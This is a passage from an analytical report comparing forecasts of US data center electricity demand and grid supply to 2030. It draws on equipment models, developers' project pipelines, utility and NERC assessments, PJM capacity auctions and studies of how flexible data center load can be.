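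The forecasts also assign every custom AI chip made for American companies to a data center in the United States, although Google, for instance, rents out computing on its own chips in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. This raises the US estimate, and Smith and colleagues had no data to correct it. Their case with 15% fewer chips partly allows for it.

Less is known about how operators use the chips. Industry experts told the laboratory that idle AI servers might draw as much as 50% of their maximum power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly. Measurements by another national laboratory point to 20%, and a hardware designer at a large chip company agreed. The estimate of 20% utilization for inference also comes from expert opinion, and it was 40% in the previous edition. These two assumptions raise the 2030 forecast by a fifth in the busier case, so a few good measurements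 from working data centers would improve the forecast considerably.

Such changes would affect consumption more than the need for new connections. Smith and colleagues point out that the busier case involves the same equipment as the reference case, so data centers would still need 148 GW of capacity but would use it more fully.

In *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on the previous edition, Smith (2025) said that forecasts for three or four years ahead can be based on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer forecasts are much more speculative. When the laboratory collected its latest data, 2030 was five years away. Its national totals also don't show where or at what hour data centers draw power.

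### AI's share of the electricity

Much of the work data centers do, such as storing files, processing payments and running companies' software, does not involve AI, and a forecast of the AI boom has to separate it from the work that does. In 2024 US data centers held about 31 million servers, of which 4.2 million had AI chips. Smith and colleagues expect nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030, almost 40% of the total. Because each draws more power than an ordinary server, they would use about 357 TWh, or 55% of all data center electricity.

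That figure excludes cooling for AI servers. At the PUE of 1.136 that the laboratory expects for AI sites, AI would use about 405 TWh, or 62% of the total. The remaining 244 TWh, which includes some storage and networking for AI, is more than all US data centers used in 2024. Power demand would therefore keep growing for a while even if companies stopped adding AI servers.

In its global figures, the IEA classifies entire data centers instead of individual servers. Enlit World, an energy trade publication, reported from the agency's April study that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025 and would use 950 TWh in 2030, slightly less than in the November outlook. Sites focused on AI would triple their use to 465 TWh, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025, and their share of the total would rise from about a third to a half. Electricity use would grow by 25% a year at AI sites and 8% at all others,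 so a single growth rate for "data centers" describes neither group well.

Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030, with inference taking the rest. A company that ran short of power would have to choose between training new models and serving more customers, and could maintain either for some time by cutting back the other.

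### Computing per watt

Computing can keep growing under a limit on power, because new chips do more work with the same electricity. The IEA reported in April that the electricity needed for an AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year. That figure combines the effects of better chips, better software and leaner models. It also overstates the savings for a company whose customers move on to harder tasks. The agency noted in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that more people are using AI and that they increasingly run agents, which need much more energy than a simple question. Data centers' total electricity use rose by 17% worldwide in 2025 despite the savings.

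For the chips alone, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the leading models had been delivering about 40% more computing per watt each year. If p is the yearly growth of power and e the yearly gain in computing per watt across all servers in use, then:

Yearly growth of computing = (1 + p) × (1 + e) − 1

If data centers keep a constant share of the grid and build no plants of their own, the power available to them grows by only 2% a year. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, their computing still grows by 43% a year and reaches almost six times its original level after five years.

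This is optimistic for the first few years, because operators replace only some of their servers at a time. A more cautious calculation starts with 100 units of power, all used by servers as efficient as the best available. Each year the operator retires a fifth of the original servers and uses the freed power, plus the 2% growth in power, to run new servers that are 40% more efficient than the previous year's. Computing rises by 11% in the first year. By the fifth year all the original servers are gone, and the operator has 3.4 times as much computing as at the start with 10% more power. Real operators would gain more from replacement, because many of their current servers are already several years old.

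A power shortage would still slow the growth of computing, even with more efficient chips. If power grew by 19% a year instead of 2%, with the same 40% annual gain from better chips, computing would grow by 67% a year. After five years, a company limited to 2% growth in power would have 54% less computing than it would with 19% growth. This matches its shortfall in power because chips improve equally in both cases. A company whose plans depend on 67% growth would have to abandon some of them, and its investors might react badly, but it would still be expanding quickly.

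The calculation also assumes that operators can afford to replace working servers and that their buildings can cool the new ones. Efficiency may not keep improving by 40% a year. If it improved by 20% a year instead, computing would still grow by 22% a year once replacement had caught up.

Some of the savings that kept consumption flat before 2014 are no longer available. Smith and colleagues estimate that AI sites had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024, so even perfect cooling and electrical systems would cut these sites' electricity use by only about 13%. Older data centers could save more, and the national average PUE for all sites was 1.45.

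Idle servers offer more room for improvement. For the example machine, which draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle, raising utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the computing but increases average power by only 38%, from 3.2 to 4.4 kilowatts. The operator needs no new servers and may need no larger grid connection, since the site must already be able to power every server at the busiest hour. Uneven demand over the day limits how far utilization can rise, but operators can fill the quiet hours with work that can wait.

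## Counts of planned data centers and utility forecasts

Other forecasters start from the data centers that developers plan to build. Market researchers such as 451 Research and BloombergNEF keep lists of sites, and utilities count the customers who have asked for a connection. Unlike a national count of chips, these lists show where the new load would appear. But many of the listed sites will open late, draw less power than planned, or never open.

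### From a list of projects to a forecast

In the latest national review by Gramlich's firm, Grid Strategies, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, list what a forecaster has to estimate for each project. Four of the estimates give its expected load in a particular year:

Expected load in 2030 = requested power × chance of opening by 2030 × share of the request that the full site will draw × share of that load reached by 2030

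A load factor then converts the result into terawatt-hours.

Suppose a 300 MW site is under construction. It has a 90% chance of opening, will draw 80% of the power its developer requested and will be full by 2030, so it adds 216 MW to the forecast. Another developer has only announced a 1,000 MW campus. It has a 30% chance of opening, would also draw 80% of its request and would be half full by 2030, so it adds 120 MW. The forecast therefore includes 336 MW of the 1,300 MW requested, mostly from the smaller site.

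Errors in these estimates multiply, so if three of them are each 20% too high, the total is 73% too high. Utilities often rely on professional judgment for these estimates. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a study of utilities' methods, Wilson and Meyer (2025) attribute this to a lack of historical data about such large sites and to how quickly the technology changes.

Duplicate requests can also inflate the total when utilities' forecasts are added together. If a developer applies to three utilities for one campus and each utility gives it a 60% chance, the national total counts that one campus as 1.8. Georgia Power's model allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, but the national total is right only if every utility does the same.

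### The 451 Research and BloombergNEF forecasts

451 Research, the S&P unit whose estimate of 64.4 GW for 2025 fits Howden's 5%, raised its 2030 forecast by 56% in ten months. In June 2025 it expected US data centers to need 117.1 GW of grid power in 2030. It raised that figure to 134.4 GW in September, as Hering and Dlin (2025) reported, and to 183.2 GW in April 2026, according to S&P Global.

BloombergNEF's long-range forecast has risen even faster. In December 2025 the firm expected 106 GW of data center demand in 2035, up 36% in seven months, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, noted that the July 2026 edition put the 2035 figure at 194 GW, about 2.5 times the April 2025 forecast. For 2030, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*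 (2026) gives 118 GW, up 52% from December. These percentages imply that in April 2025 the firm expected about 78 GW in 2035, and that by December it expected that amount in 2030.

Developers' announcements caused much of the increase. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) attributed the December revision mainly to new early-stage projects. BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for the July revision was the 101 GW that developers had added to the US project pipeline since December. Its list now includes more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt, a size its analysts considered large a year earlier. A forecast based on announced projects tends to rise when developers announce more, even if they have not yet found the power. 451 Research warns in an S&P Global report that some current plans may be delayed or not materialize.

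Both firms nevertheless underestimated capacity in 2025. The country ended the year with more than 47 GW of installed data center capacity, 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). 451 Research's figure for the year, 64.4 GW, was 11% above the 58 GW it had forecast that June. These errors are evidence that forecasters don't always exaggerate, but they are a poor guide to campuses planned for 2030, because builders had already started most of the sites that opened in 2025.

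BloombergNEF also tested its forecast against expected sales of AI chips. If nothing else limited construction, the chips would require 207 GW of US data centers by 2033, 63 GW more than the firm expects companies to build. BloombergNEF attributes the difference to energy constraints. In 2030, the chips would require about 160 GW, 42 GW more than the forecast. The true shortfall would be larger, because the chip scenario covers only AI servers. Companies could reduce the shortfall by retiring old chips sooner, installing more chips abroad, buying fewer or building data centers faster.

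The 118 GW forecast therefore already includes a power shortage. Even so, capacity would grow by about 20% a year, to two and a half times its 2025 level.

### Comparison with Howden's 190 GW

The table compares these forecasts with the roughly 190 GW that Howden's figures imply for 2030. It also includes 451 Research's capacity forecast from S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026).

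| Forecast | Measure | 2025 | 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 Research, June 2025 | Grid power | 58 GW | 117 GW | 15% |
| 451 Research, September 2025 | Grid power | 62 GW | 134 GW | 17% |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | Grid power | 64 GW | 183 GW | 23% |
| 451 Research, June 2026 | Capacity | 62 GW (March 2026) | 152 GW | at least 20% |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | Installed capacity | 47 GW | 118 GW | 20% |
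| Implied by Howden, November 2026 | Power from all sources | 72 GW | 190 GW | 21% |

Howden's figure is 56 GW above the September 2025 forecast but only 7 GW above the April 2026 one. Most of the 56 GW gap therefore comes from the date of the forecast, and differences in scope or unit can account for little of it.

The April forecast also nearly reproduces Howden's result. If data centers kept a constant share of a grid growing 2% a year, their 64.4 GW would become 71 GW by 2030. They would need another 112 GW to reach the forecast's 183 GW, which is close to Howden's 110 GW. The gap would be 61% of the power they need, compared with Howden's 58%. Howden may have taken its 2030 demand from this forecast instead of extending a growth rate itself, so the similar results may not be independent evidence.

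Scope and unit matter more for the 152 GW capacity forecast. The grid power series covers fewer kinds of data center but includes power for cooling and lighting. In a capacity chart that S&P Global published, 451 Research counted all types of data center, including those companies run for themselves, but measured only IT power. If the 152 GW is also IT power, adding 21% for cooling and electrical losses would bring it to 183 GW. The close match with the grid power series is partly luck, since the two series cover different sites.

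BloombergNEF's 118 GW is much further from Howden's figure, mainly because it starts from a lower count. If the 72 GW that Howden's figures imply for 2025 grew at BloombergNEF's rate, it would reach about 181 GW in 2030. 451 Research and BloombergNEF evidently define data center demand differently. 451 Research's figures put Virginia alone at 13 GW in 2025, while BloombergNEF counted about 16 GW across all of PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states.

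The largest apparent gap is with S&P's forecast of 728 TWh for 2030, which S&P Global Energy describes as its base forecast. Converting it into gigawatts takes several steps:

- The average load is 728 ÷ 8.76, or 83 GW.
- Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, reported a load factor of 82% for large data centers in 2024, measured against their highest load. At that rate the highest load would be 83 ÷ 0.82, or 101 GW.
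- Smith and colleagues assume that average load is 50% of connection capacity. On that basis data centers would need 83 ÷ 0.5, or 166 GW, of connections.

All three results describe the same amount of electricity. The choice of unit can therefore account for 83 of the 107 GW between the average load and Howden's 190 GW. Much of the rest may be because the forecast predates the April revision. The forecast may also be cautious. Jaffe (2025), in *Soaring data center demand for power spurs coal, natural gas, and nuclear*, reported it as S&P's low-end forecast, and S&P Global gave the same label to a similar projection for North America.

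Howden's implied demand is at the top of the published range, but other forecasters are close to it. Nathalie Limandibhratha of BloombergNEF told reporters that estimates of installed capacity in 2030 differ by about 100 GW, with her firm's in the middle. According to Utility Dive, Bank of America analysts expect data centers to add roughly 125 GW of load in five years, slightly more than the 118 GW increase that Howden's figures imply.

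Forecasts of energy use vary almost as widely. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, by EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, starts from state data on sites that are operating, under construction or announced. It projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030. The equipment model's 11.8% is in the lower half of that range.

### Utilities' own forecasts

Utilities and regional grid operators file forecasts with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power markets. Wilson and colleagues added up the 2025 filings and included a later update for the central states. The combined forecasts show the national summer peak in demand rising from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030, an increase of 166 GW. Filings from three years earlier showed five-year growth of 24 GW. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 166 GW increase, factories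 for 30 GW, oil, gas and mining for 10 GW, and all other growth for roughly 30 GW.

These figures conflict with Howden's assumption of a constant share, under which data centers would get only 7 or 8 GW more from the grid by 2030. Utilities are preparing for more than ten times that increase. However, a load forecast doesn't guarantee supply, and only a few utilities adjusted theirs for shortages of power plants or transmission lines.

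Wilson and colleagues think the utilities' total of 90 GW is about 25 GW too high. They compared it with the investment bank TD Cowen's 65 GW projection, which was based on chip shipments, and with the roughly 60 GW of data centers that Cleanview listed as due to open by the end of 2029. This criticism is weaker now than it was in November 2025. TD Cowen's projection dates from 2024, and market researchers have since raised their forecasts. BloombergNEF now expects about 71 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030, and 451 Research expects 119 GW.

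Utilities' forecasts have also been too low recently. In 2022 they expected national peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but the increase was 25 GW in the 2025 forecasts.

The national total combines forecasts made in very different ways. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, cut 62 GW from the 2030 figures its local utilities supplied, and still expects its peak to grow by 10% a year. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, leaves new data centers out of its forecast because it expects them to provide their own power. Some utilities may also assume that new customers will run at full load almost constantly. Wilson and colleagues calculate that the forecasts imply a load factor of 96% for all new demand, compared with the 82% that Dominion reported and the 80% that Duke Energy uses for planning.

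By June 2026 utilities' expectations had risen further. Ben Levitt of S&P Global said in a webinar that their resource plans, which set out the power plants they intend to build or buy, included 700 TWh of new data center demand over the next five years. That is an average of 80 GW, and nearly twice S&P's own forecast of 362 TWh of growth between 2025 and 2030. Levitt added that demand expectations had risen by an average of 30% per quarter since early 2024.

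If utilities overestimate demand and build enough plants to meet their forecasts, a shortage in 2030 becomes less likely, but other customers may have to pay for idle plants. If utilities can't build what their plans require, demand may exceed supply even if it is lower than they forecast.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

In 2025, customers had asked American Electric Power (AEP), a utility operating in 11 states, for 190 GW of new power, five times the size of its system. They had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW for data centers. AEP uses the commitments in its forecast, so the forecast excludes most of the requests.

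Its Ohio subsidiary must charge large data centers for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, under a take-or-pay tariff that the state's utility commission ordered in July 2025. By September data center requests had fallen from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, at 36 sites. Hering and Dlin quote analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who said the tariff was removing duplicate and speculative requests. Some of the drop may also have come from developers with real plans who left for states with easier terms.

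Stricter vetting of planned data centers also led the regional grid operator PJM to lower its demand forecast for 2026 to 2030, S&P Global (2026) reported in May. S&P Global's analysts called this a near-term reprieve but still expected a long-term challenge.

Developers file extra requests because a place in the queue costs little. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026) argue in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* that some companies also announce huge projects to intimidate rivals, reassure investors or win government incentives. The paper calls the result "bragawatts". Other companies set dates they cannot meet. The paper comes from Oxford's Smith School and Marex, a financial services firm that serves commodity traders and funded the research.

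Their evidence for a gap between plans and results is weaker than their account of the motives. For the main North American markets, they compare about 1,750 MW delivered in 2024 with more than 3,000 MW under construction, a ratio of 58%. But a large data center takes more than a year to build, and some of those sites were probably never due in 2024, so the comparison can't separate late projects from those on schedule.

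### How many projects developers finish

Analysts at Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies the industry, have identified 377 proposals worldwide since early 2021 for campuses that would need more than 100 MW. They regularly compare each project's progress with its original plan. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), they expect developers to build half of the proposed campuses, and expect half of those to reach their planned power. They conclude that data centers will actively use 25% of the total planned power.

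That last step counts completed projects that fall short of their plans as using no power. If those projects averaged half their planned power, the total would be 37.5% instead of 25%.

Developers in North America proposed 67 GW from 2021 to 2024 and 144 GW in 2025, a total of 211 GW. A quarter of this is 53 GW, and 37.5% is 79 GW. Adding either amount to the 47 GW that BloombergNEF counted in the United States at the end of 2025 gives roughly 100 to 126 GW, which is close to BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 and far below Howden's 190 GW. The sum is rough because Uptime's count includes Canada, omits smaller sites and anything announced in 2026, and has no completion dates.

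The 50% completion rate is consistent with the present state of the older proposals. Of the 250 that Uptime recorded from 2021 to 2024, 12% had opened their early phases and 37% were working toward doing so. Another 48% were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and developers had canceled 3%. Few of these projects have a final outcome yet, so some stalled sites may recover and some that appear on track may fail.

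The older proposals may also be a poor guide to the newer ones. The older ones averaged 500 MW, while those from 2025 averaged about 1,400 MW. A few giant projects can change the total considerably, because the six largest in North America account for 40 of the 211 GW. The largest is an 11 GW campus that Fermi America and the Texas Tech University System plan to build in Amarillo, Texas.

Companies that had never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW, according to BloombergNEF. In early 2015, the typical project among the largest was about twice the size of its developer's largest completed project. By the end of 2025, the typical project was almost nine times the size of its developer's largest completed one. BloombergNEF says inexperience makes these projects riskier but will not necessarily lead to cancellations.

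Development time also limits what developers can finish by 2030. The four largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, take an average of 5.3 years to develop a site, and other developers take 8.4. Nearly all of the difference arises before construction, when developers are securing land, permits and power. At that pace, a project that began in mid-2026 would open in late 2031 if one of the four developed it, or in late 2034 if another developer did. BloombergNEF reports that development times are getting shorter, but most of the capacity that opens by 2030 will have to come from projects already under way.

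### What AI companies say they need

AI companies' announcements are also an uncertain guide to demand, because the stated size of a campus depends on which phases the company includes. Uptime lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 7 GW. Two months earlier, Wilson and colleagues had written that Meta's Louisiana campus would need more than 2 GW, and that the utility Entergy was starting to build a substation for it. The smaller figure is a better guide to what the local grid must supply in the next few years, and the larger one to what Meta hopes to build eventually.

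Adding such announcements to developers' plans would count some demand twice. Companies that rent out space account for about 80% of the power in Uptime's 2025 proposals, and their tenants often include the large cloud companies. An AI company that says it needs a gigawatt and a developer that announces a gigawatt campus may be describing the same project.

Signed contracts are better evidence of what these companies intend. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had contracted for nearly 135 GW of clean power by February 2026, five times as much as in 2022. This total doesn't measure US data center demand, because it includes projects outside the United States and because more than half of the tech industry's recent contracts are for solar farms, which produce their full output for only part of the day.

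## Studies of how much the grid can supply

Howden's 2% a year is an accurate average for the growth of grid capacity since 2000. US generating capacity was about 812 GW in 2000, according to federal statistics, and Howden's 5% share in 2025 implies a capacity of roughly 1,290 GW, which means growth of 1.9% a year. But the average is a poor guide to 2030 because companies are now building much faster. Most of what they build, however, is solar panels and batteries, which help less at times of high demand than the gas plants of the early 2000s.

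### Capacity added in 2025 and 2026

The Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) shows that companies added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries in 2025, the most in any year since 2002. At the start of 2026, developers planned to add another 86 GW that year, which would be a record.

| Type | Added in 2025 | Planned for 2026 |
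|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27.2 GW | 43.4 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW | 24 GW |
| Wind | less than 5.9 GW | 11.8 GW |
| Natural gas | 5.7 GW after closures | 6.3 GW |
| All types | 53 GW | 86 GW |

The gas figure for 2025 comes from Electrek (2026), which used the same agency's data to show the change in capacity after closures. Renewable and battery capacity, including rooftop solar, grew by 55.8 GW. Fossil fuel and nuclear capacity together grew by only 0.8 GW, because coal closures canceled out most of the new gas capacity.

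The total increase of 56.6 GW is about 4.4% of 1,290 GW, more than twice Howden's rate of 2%. If the grid kept growing that fast each year, it would gain about 310 GW by 2030, compared with 134 GW at Howden's rate. That would leave much more power for data centers if their share could rise above Howden's 5%.

### Why firm capacity grows more slowly

Planners measure a plant's firm capacity by how much more demand it lets the grid meet without raising the risk of a shortage. If 1,000 MW of new solar panels let a region meet 200 MW more demand, planners credit the panels with 20% of their maximum output.

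This credit falls as companies build more solar farms. The first ones help on hot afternoons, when air conditioners push up demand. Once a region has enough of them, the hardest hours to supply come after sunset, when another solar farm contributes nothing. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) describes this shift in Texas, where the grid operator ERCOT now gives solar much less credit than before. Batteries can carry solar power into the evening, but most run out after a few hours, too soon to cover a long cold spell.

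Solar and wind already make up a large part of the grid. GreentechLead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025* cites projections that they will reach 431 GW by the end of 2026, about a third of US generating capacity.

NERC found that batteries, wind and solar added 23 GW of capacity at peak hours across North America from 2024 to 2025, while fossil fuel plants lost 21 GW, leaving a net gain of only 2 GW. Closures probably explain little of the loss, since US fossil fuel capacity rose slightly in 2025. Planners lowered their estimates of how much capacity they can count on from existing plants. This was the main reason that MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, counted 8.8 GW less from sources such as coal and gas.

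If planners credit solar and wind at 20% of their maximum output, batteries at 60% and gas at 80%, the 86 GW planned for 2026 would provide roughly 30 GW of firm capacity. These credits are assumptions, and real ones vary by region and season. Utilities forecast in 2025 that national peak demand would rise by an average of 33 GW a year until 2030, so even a record year of construction might not keep up.

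### The national reliability assessment

NERC collected the plans of utilities and grid operators in July 2025 and published its assessment in January 2026. It found that 13 of 23 regions in North America face supply problems within ten years. It projected that summer peak demand would rise by 224 GW over that time, compared with 132 GW in the previous year's assessment. Data centers account for most of the increase.

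The assessment simulates supply and demand in every hour of 2027 and 2029. NERC rates a region as high risk if it expects the region to have more than 2.4 hours of shortage a year, leave more than 0.002% of its customers' electricity demand unmet, or miss its own reliability target. The table shows the five US regions that meet at least one of these criteria in 2029, and four that do not.

| Region | Reserve margin in 2026 | Reserve margin in 2029 | Target for 2029 | Expected hours of shortage in 2029 |
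|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 29.7% | 18.9% | 23.9% | 10 |
| MISO | 11.0% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 6.6 |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 28.2% | 30.8% | 13.8% | 3.6 |
| Basin (mainly Utah and southern Idaho) | 36.3% | 19.7% | 12.4% | 310 |
| Northwest (winter) | 30.2% | 19.1% | 15.8% | 85 |
| Southeast (mainly Georgia and Alabama) | 35.9% | 24.9% | 15.0% | 0 |
| Southwest | 41.1% | 38.4% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Florida | 27.4% | 22.6% | 15.0% | 0 |
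| California | 53.2% | 45.6% | 19.7% | 0 |

Of these nine regions, only PJM misses its 2029 reserve margin target. The Basin region comfortably exceeds its target, yet NERC expects it to be short of power for 310 hours. The margin describes only the yearly peak, so it may not reflect shortages at other hours, such as summer evenings in a region that relies on new solar farms.

Texas has a high reserve margin because NERC counts data centers and other large customers as part of the reserve. A June 2025 state law lets ERCOT cut electricity to new large customers in an emergency. Under this law, ERCOT expects to be able to reduce demand by 53 GW in 2030, up from 13 GW in 2026. New data centers therefore have little effect on the calculated margin, but they could lose power when the grid is under strain.

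The shortages are serious by grid-planning standards but cover a small part of the year. NERC expects PJM customers to go without 67,581 megawatt-hours in 2029. Spread over ten hours, that is an average shortfall of about 6.8 GW.

The assessment may underestimate new supply. It leaves out most projects in the fast-track programs that federal regulators approved in 2025. In MISO alone, these could add more than 20 GW of summer capacity by 2030 and remove the shortfall. Owners can also postpone plant closures, and ERCOT and PJM have since found that some large customers will arrive later than planned. Grid Strategies, Gramlich's consulting firm, found that NERC assumed less new generation than other forecasters did. However, NERC assumes that the plants and power lines it does count will open on time.

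### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM, the largest US grid operator, pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year. Plant owners offer firm capacity at an auction, where customers can also offer to reduce their demand. PJM tries to buy enough that it expects shortages on no more than one day in ten years.

The grid operator PJM has now failed to buy enough capacity in two auctions in a row. In July 2026 it bought capacity for the year starting in June 2028, and its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives a shortfall of 6.8 GW, or about 4% of the firm capacity required. The reserve margin was 14.7%, compared with a target of 20%. The December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, fell 6.5 GW short, the first such failure since PJM created the auctions in 2007. PJM notes that it may still be able to serve all its customers, but with thinner reserves and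 more risk.

New power plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW in July, down from 774 MW in December. Total firm capacity on offer rose by 3.4 GW, mainly because PJM gave existing plants more credit and owners held back less capacity.

Higher prices would not have helped much in the short run. The price reached its legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap, the price rose to $555 but capacity increased by only 77 MW. The simulation used the offers that owners had made, so it can't measure how many more plants developers might have proposed if they had expected $555. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the capacity was due, instead of the usual three years or more, which left little time to build a new plant.

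Howden's figure of 2% annual growth is far too high for PJM's region, which includes Northern Virginia's data centers. PJM counted 191.3 GW of generating capacity there for the auction year 2018–2019 and 193.4 GW for 2028–2029, an increase of 1% in ten years. Growth of 2% a year would have added 22%.

The auction result was also worse than NERC's assessment had suggested. NERC expected PJM to have a reserve margin of 24.3% in 2028 and to stay above its target until 2029. But NERC counts plants that exist or are far along in development, while the auction counts only capacity that owners commit. Plants that owners did not offer, or that sell their capacity outside the region, totaled 8.5 GW, nearly as much as the 8.7 GW of installed capacity that PJM lacked. Not all of that capacity could have helped close the gap, because some of the plants will be unavailable for part of the year.

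The *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026), by the grid operator PJM, describes a "transition gap" in which demand has temporarily outpaced construction. Utility Dive reported in July that PJM's board was preparing to ask federal regulators to approve an additional auction for new capacity. The board also wanted a "connect and manage" plan, under which PJM could connect data centers that bring no new power supply and cut their power when supply is short.

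### Estimates of the power available for AI

The research group Epoch AI tried to work out how far a lack of power would limit AI. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, compared four possible limits on training larger models: power, chips, data and the time that signals take to pass through the computers. The estimate for power had several steps:

- US data centers used about 20 GW on average, which corresponded to roughly 40 GW of capacity.
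- Growth of 15% a year would bring capacity to about 90 GW by 2030.
- Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI.
- The largest company might control a third of AI's share and put 80% of its part into training one model, or about 8 GW.

The researchers expected a training run that followed past trends to need about 6 GW in 2030. Their central estimate of the available power was enough for such a run, but their range ran from 2 to 45 GW. They concluded that power would probably be the first limit to take effect, but only after companies had trained models with about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Rapid growth could therefore continue for several more years before power limited it.

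The 15% growth rate came mostly from forecasts of how much power data centers would use, which the researchers acknowledged made their estimate of possible supply conservative. BloombergNEF now expects 118 GW of data centers in 2030, well above the researchers' figure of 90 GW.

Epoch AI has since become more optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 commentary subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think". In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, published in July, Ostrovsky (2026) projected from current trends that US AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030. Smith and colleagues' equipment model implies a similar figure, since its 405 TWh for AI in 2030 would require about 92 GW of capacity at a load factor of 50%.

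Ostrovsky thinks supply will "probably" keep up, because companies that can afford AI chips can also afford power. US generation stayed flat in the past because demand was flat, and electricity prices barely changed after inflation. The argument is convincing on whether companies can pay for power, but weaker on whether they can get it soon enough. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that companies could expand the power supply quickly within three to five years of deciding to do so. A company that decides now might therefore get the power between late 2029 and late 2031. PJM's auctions also attracted little new capacity, even at the highest price allowed.

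In June, *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026) covered a warning from the research firm Gartner that access to power, rather than chips, might hold back AI by 2030. Analysts whom Smith and colleagues consulted saw chips as the limit. The article's headline and summary give no figure in gigawatts to compare with Howden's 110 GW. TechRadar published the article, so it had used the word "halt" five months before it covered Howden.

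POWER Magazine's *AI's Obstacle* (2026), an article by a generator maker, puts the gap between data center demand and grid supply at more than 50 GW by 2030. Its summary gives no source for the number and recommends generators and batteries to fill the gap. According to S&P Global, an August 2025 report by EPRI and Epoch AI found that AI's total power demand in the US could rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. That would be a gap of 50 GW only if the grid supplied no power to AI. BloombergNEF's estimate of a 42 GW shortfall in 2030 is more clearly grounded in expected chip sales.

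*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks chip orders and individual sites. According to these figures, more than 80 GW of data centers in development could open by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. However, 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh a year. Either the 80 GW excludes cooling and other equipment, or the energy figure is too high.

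### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Much of the grid's capacity is idle most of the time. US plants produced 477 GW on average in 2023, about 40% of their combined maximum of around 1,200 GW, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. Some of the unused capacity is solar and wind power that is unavailable without sun or wind, but much of it is gas and coal plants that companies keep ready for periods of high demand. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) similarly argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them.

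New customers could use the idle plants if they reduced their demand at the busiest times. Suppose demand in a region peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 95 GW for only 40 hours a year. New data centers that draw a constant 5 GW would push the total above 100 GW only in those hours. The region could serve them without a new power plant if they cut their use by half on average during that time, which would reduce their annual consumption by 100 gigawatt-hours out of 43,800, or 0.23%.

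Researchers at Duke University applied this reasoning to most of the country in 2025. They took past hourly demand in 22 regions, added a constant new load, and assumed this load would shrink whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's past seasonal peak. They found room for 76 GW if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use. That is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year, although most of the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. At 1%, they found room for 126 GW. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025), a Goldman Sachs paper, uses this range of 76 to 126 GW as its estimate of slack in the US grid.

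The 76 GW would provide about 660 TWh a year, more than the 457 TWh by which Smith and colleagues expect data centers' use to grow from 2024 to 2030. Existing plants would have to burn more fuel to produce this electricity. In Carter and colleagues' higher case, existing gas and coal plants supply 55% to 85% of the extra electricity in 2030, because equipment shortages, long connection queues and slow permits leave little time to build more.

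Several of the Duke study's assumptions are optimistic. It uses past demand, but utilities expect factories, oil and gas companies and other customers to add about 70 GW to the national peak by 2030, which would take up some of the same spare capacity. Past peaks are also an imperfect measure of what today's plants can supply, because some of the plants that met those peaks have closed. Plants also need maintenance, which companies usually schedule for spring and fall, and a data center that runs all year would make it harder to find time for repairs. NERC warns that MISO could face shortages in spring and fall if demand is high while wind and sunshine are weak.

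### How much demand data centers can cut

The Duke researchers estimated how much flexible load the grid could accept, but did not establish that data centers could be that flexible. In their calculation, the new load has to switch off entirely at a region's peak, because other customers already use all the capacity. New data centers could therefore use the 76 GW only if they gave up all their grid power for at least a short time each year.

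Ember, an energy think tank in London, estimates in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* (October 2026) that only 3% of global data center capacity will be able to shift its demand to other times or places by 2030. About 87% will run cloud services, companies' own software and AI inference, which have to respond to users immediately. Shifting could lower peak demand by less than 0.6% in seven of the nine markets that Ember studied, which include Texas, California and New York. In the US, 0.6% of the summer peak of 829 GW is about 5 GW.

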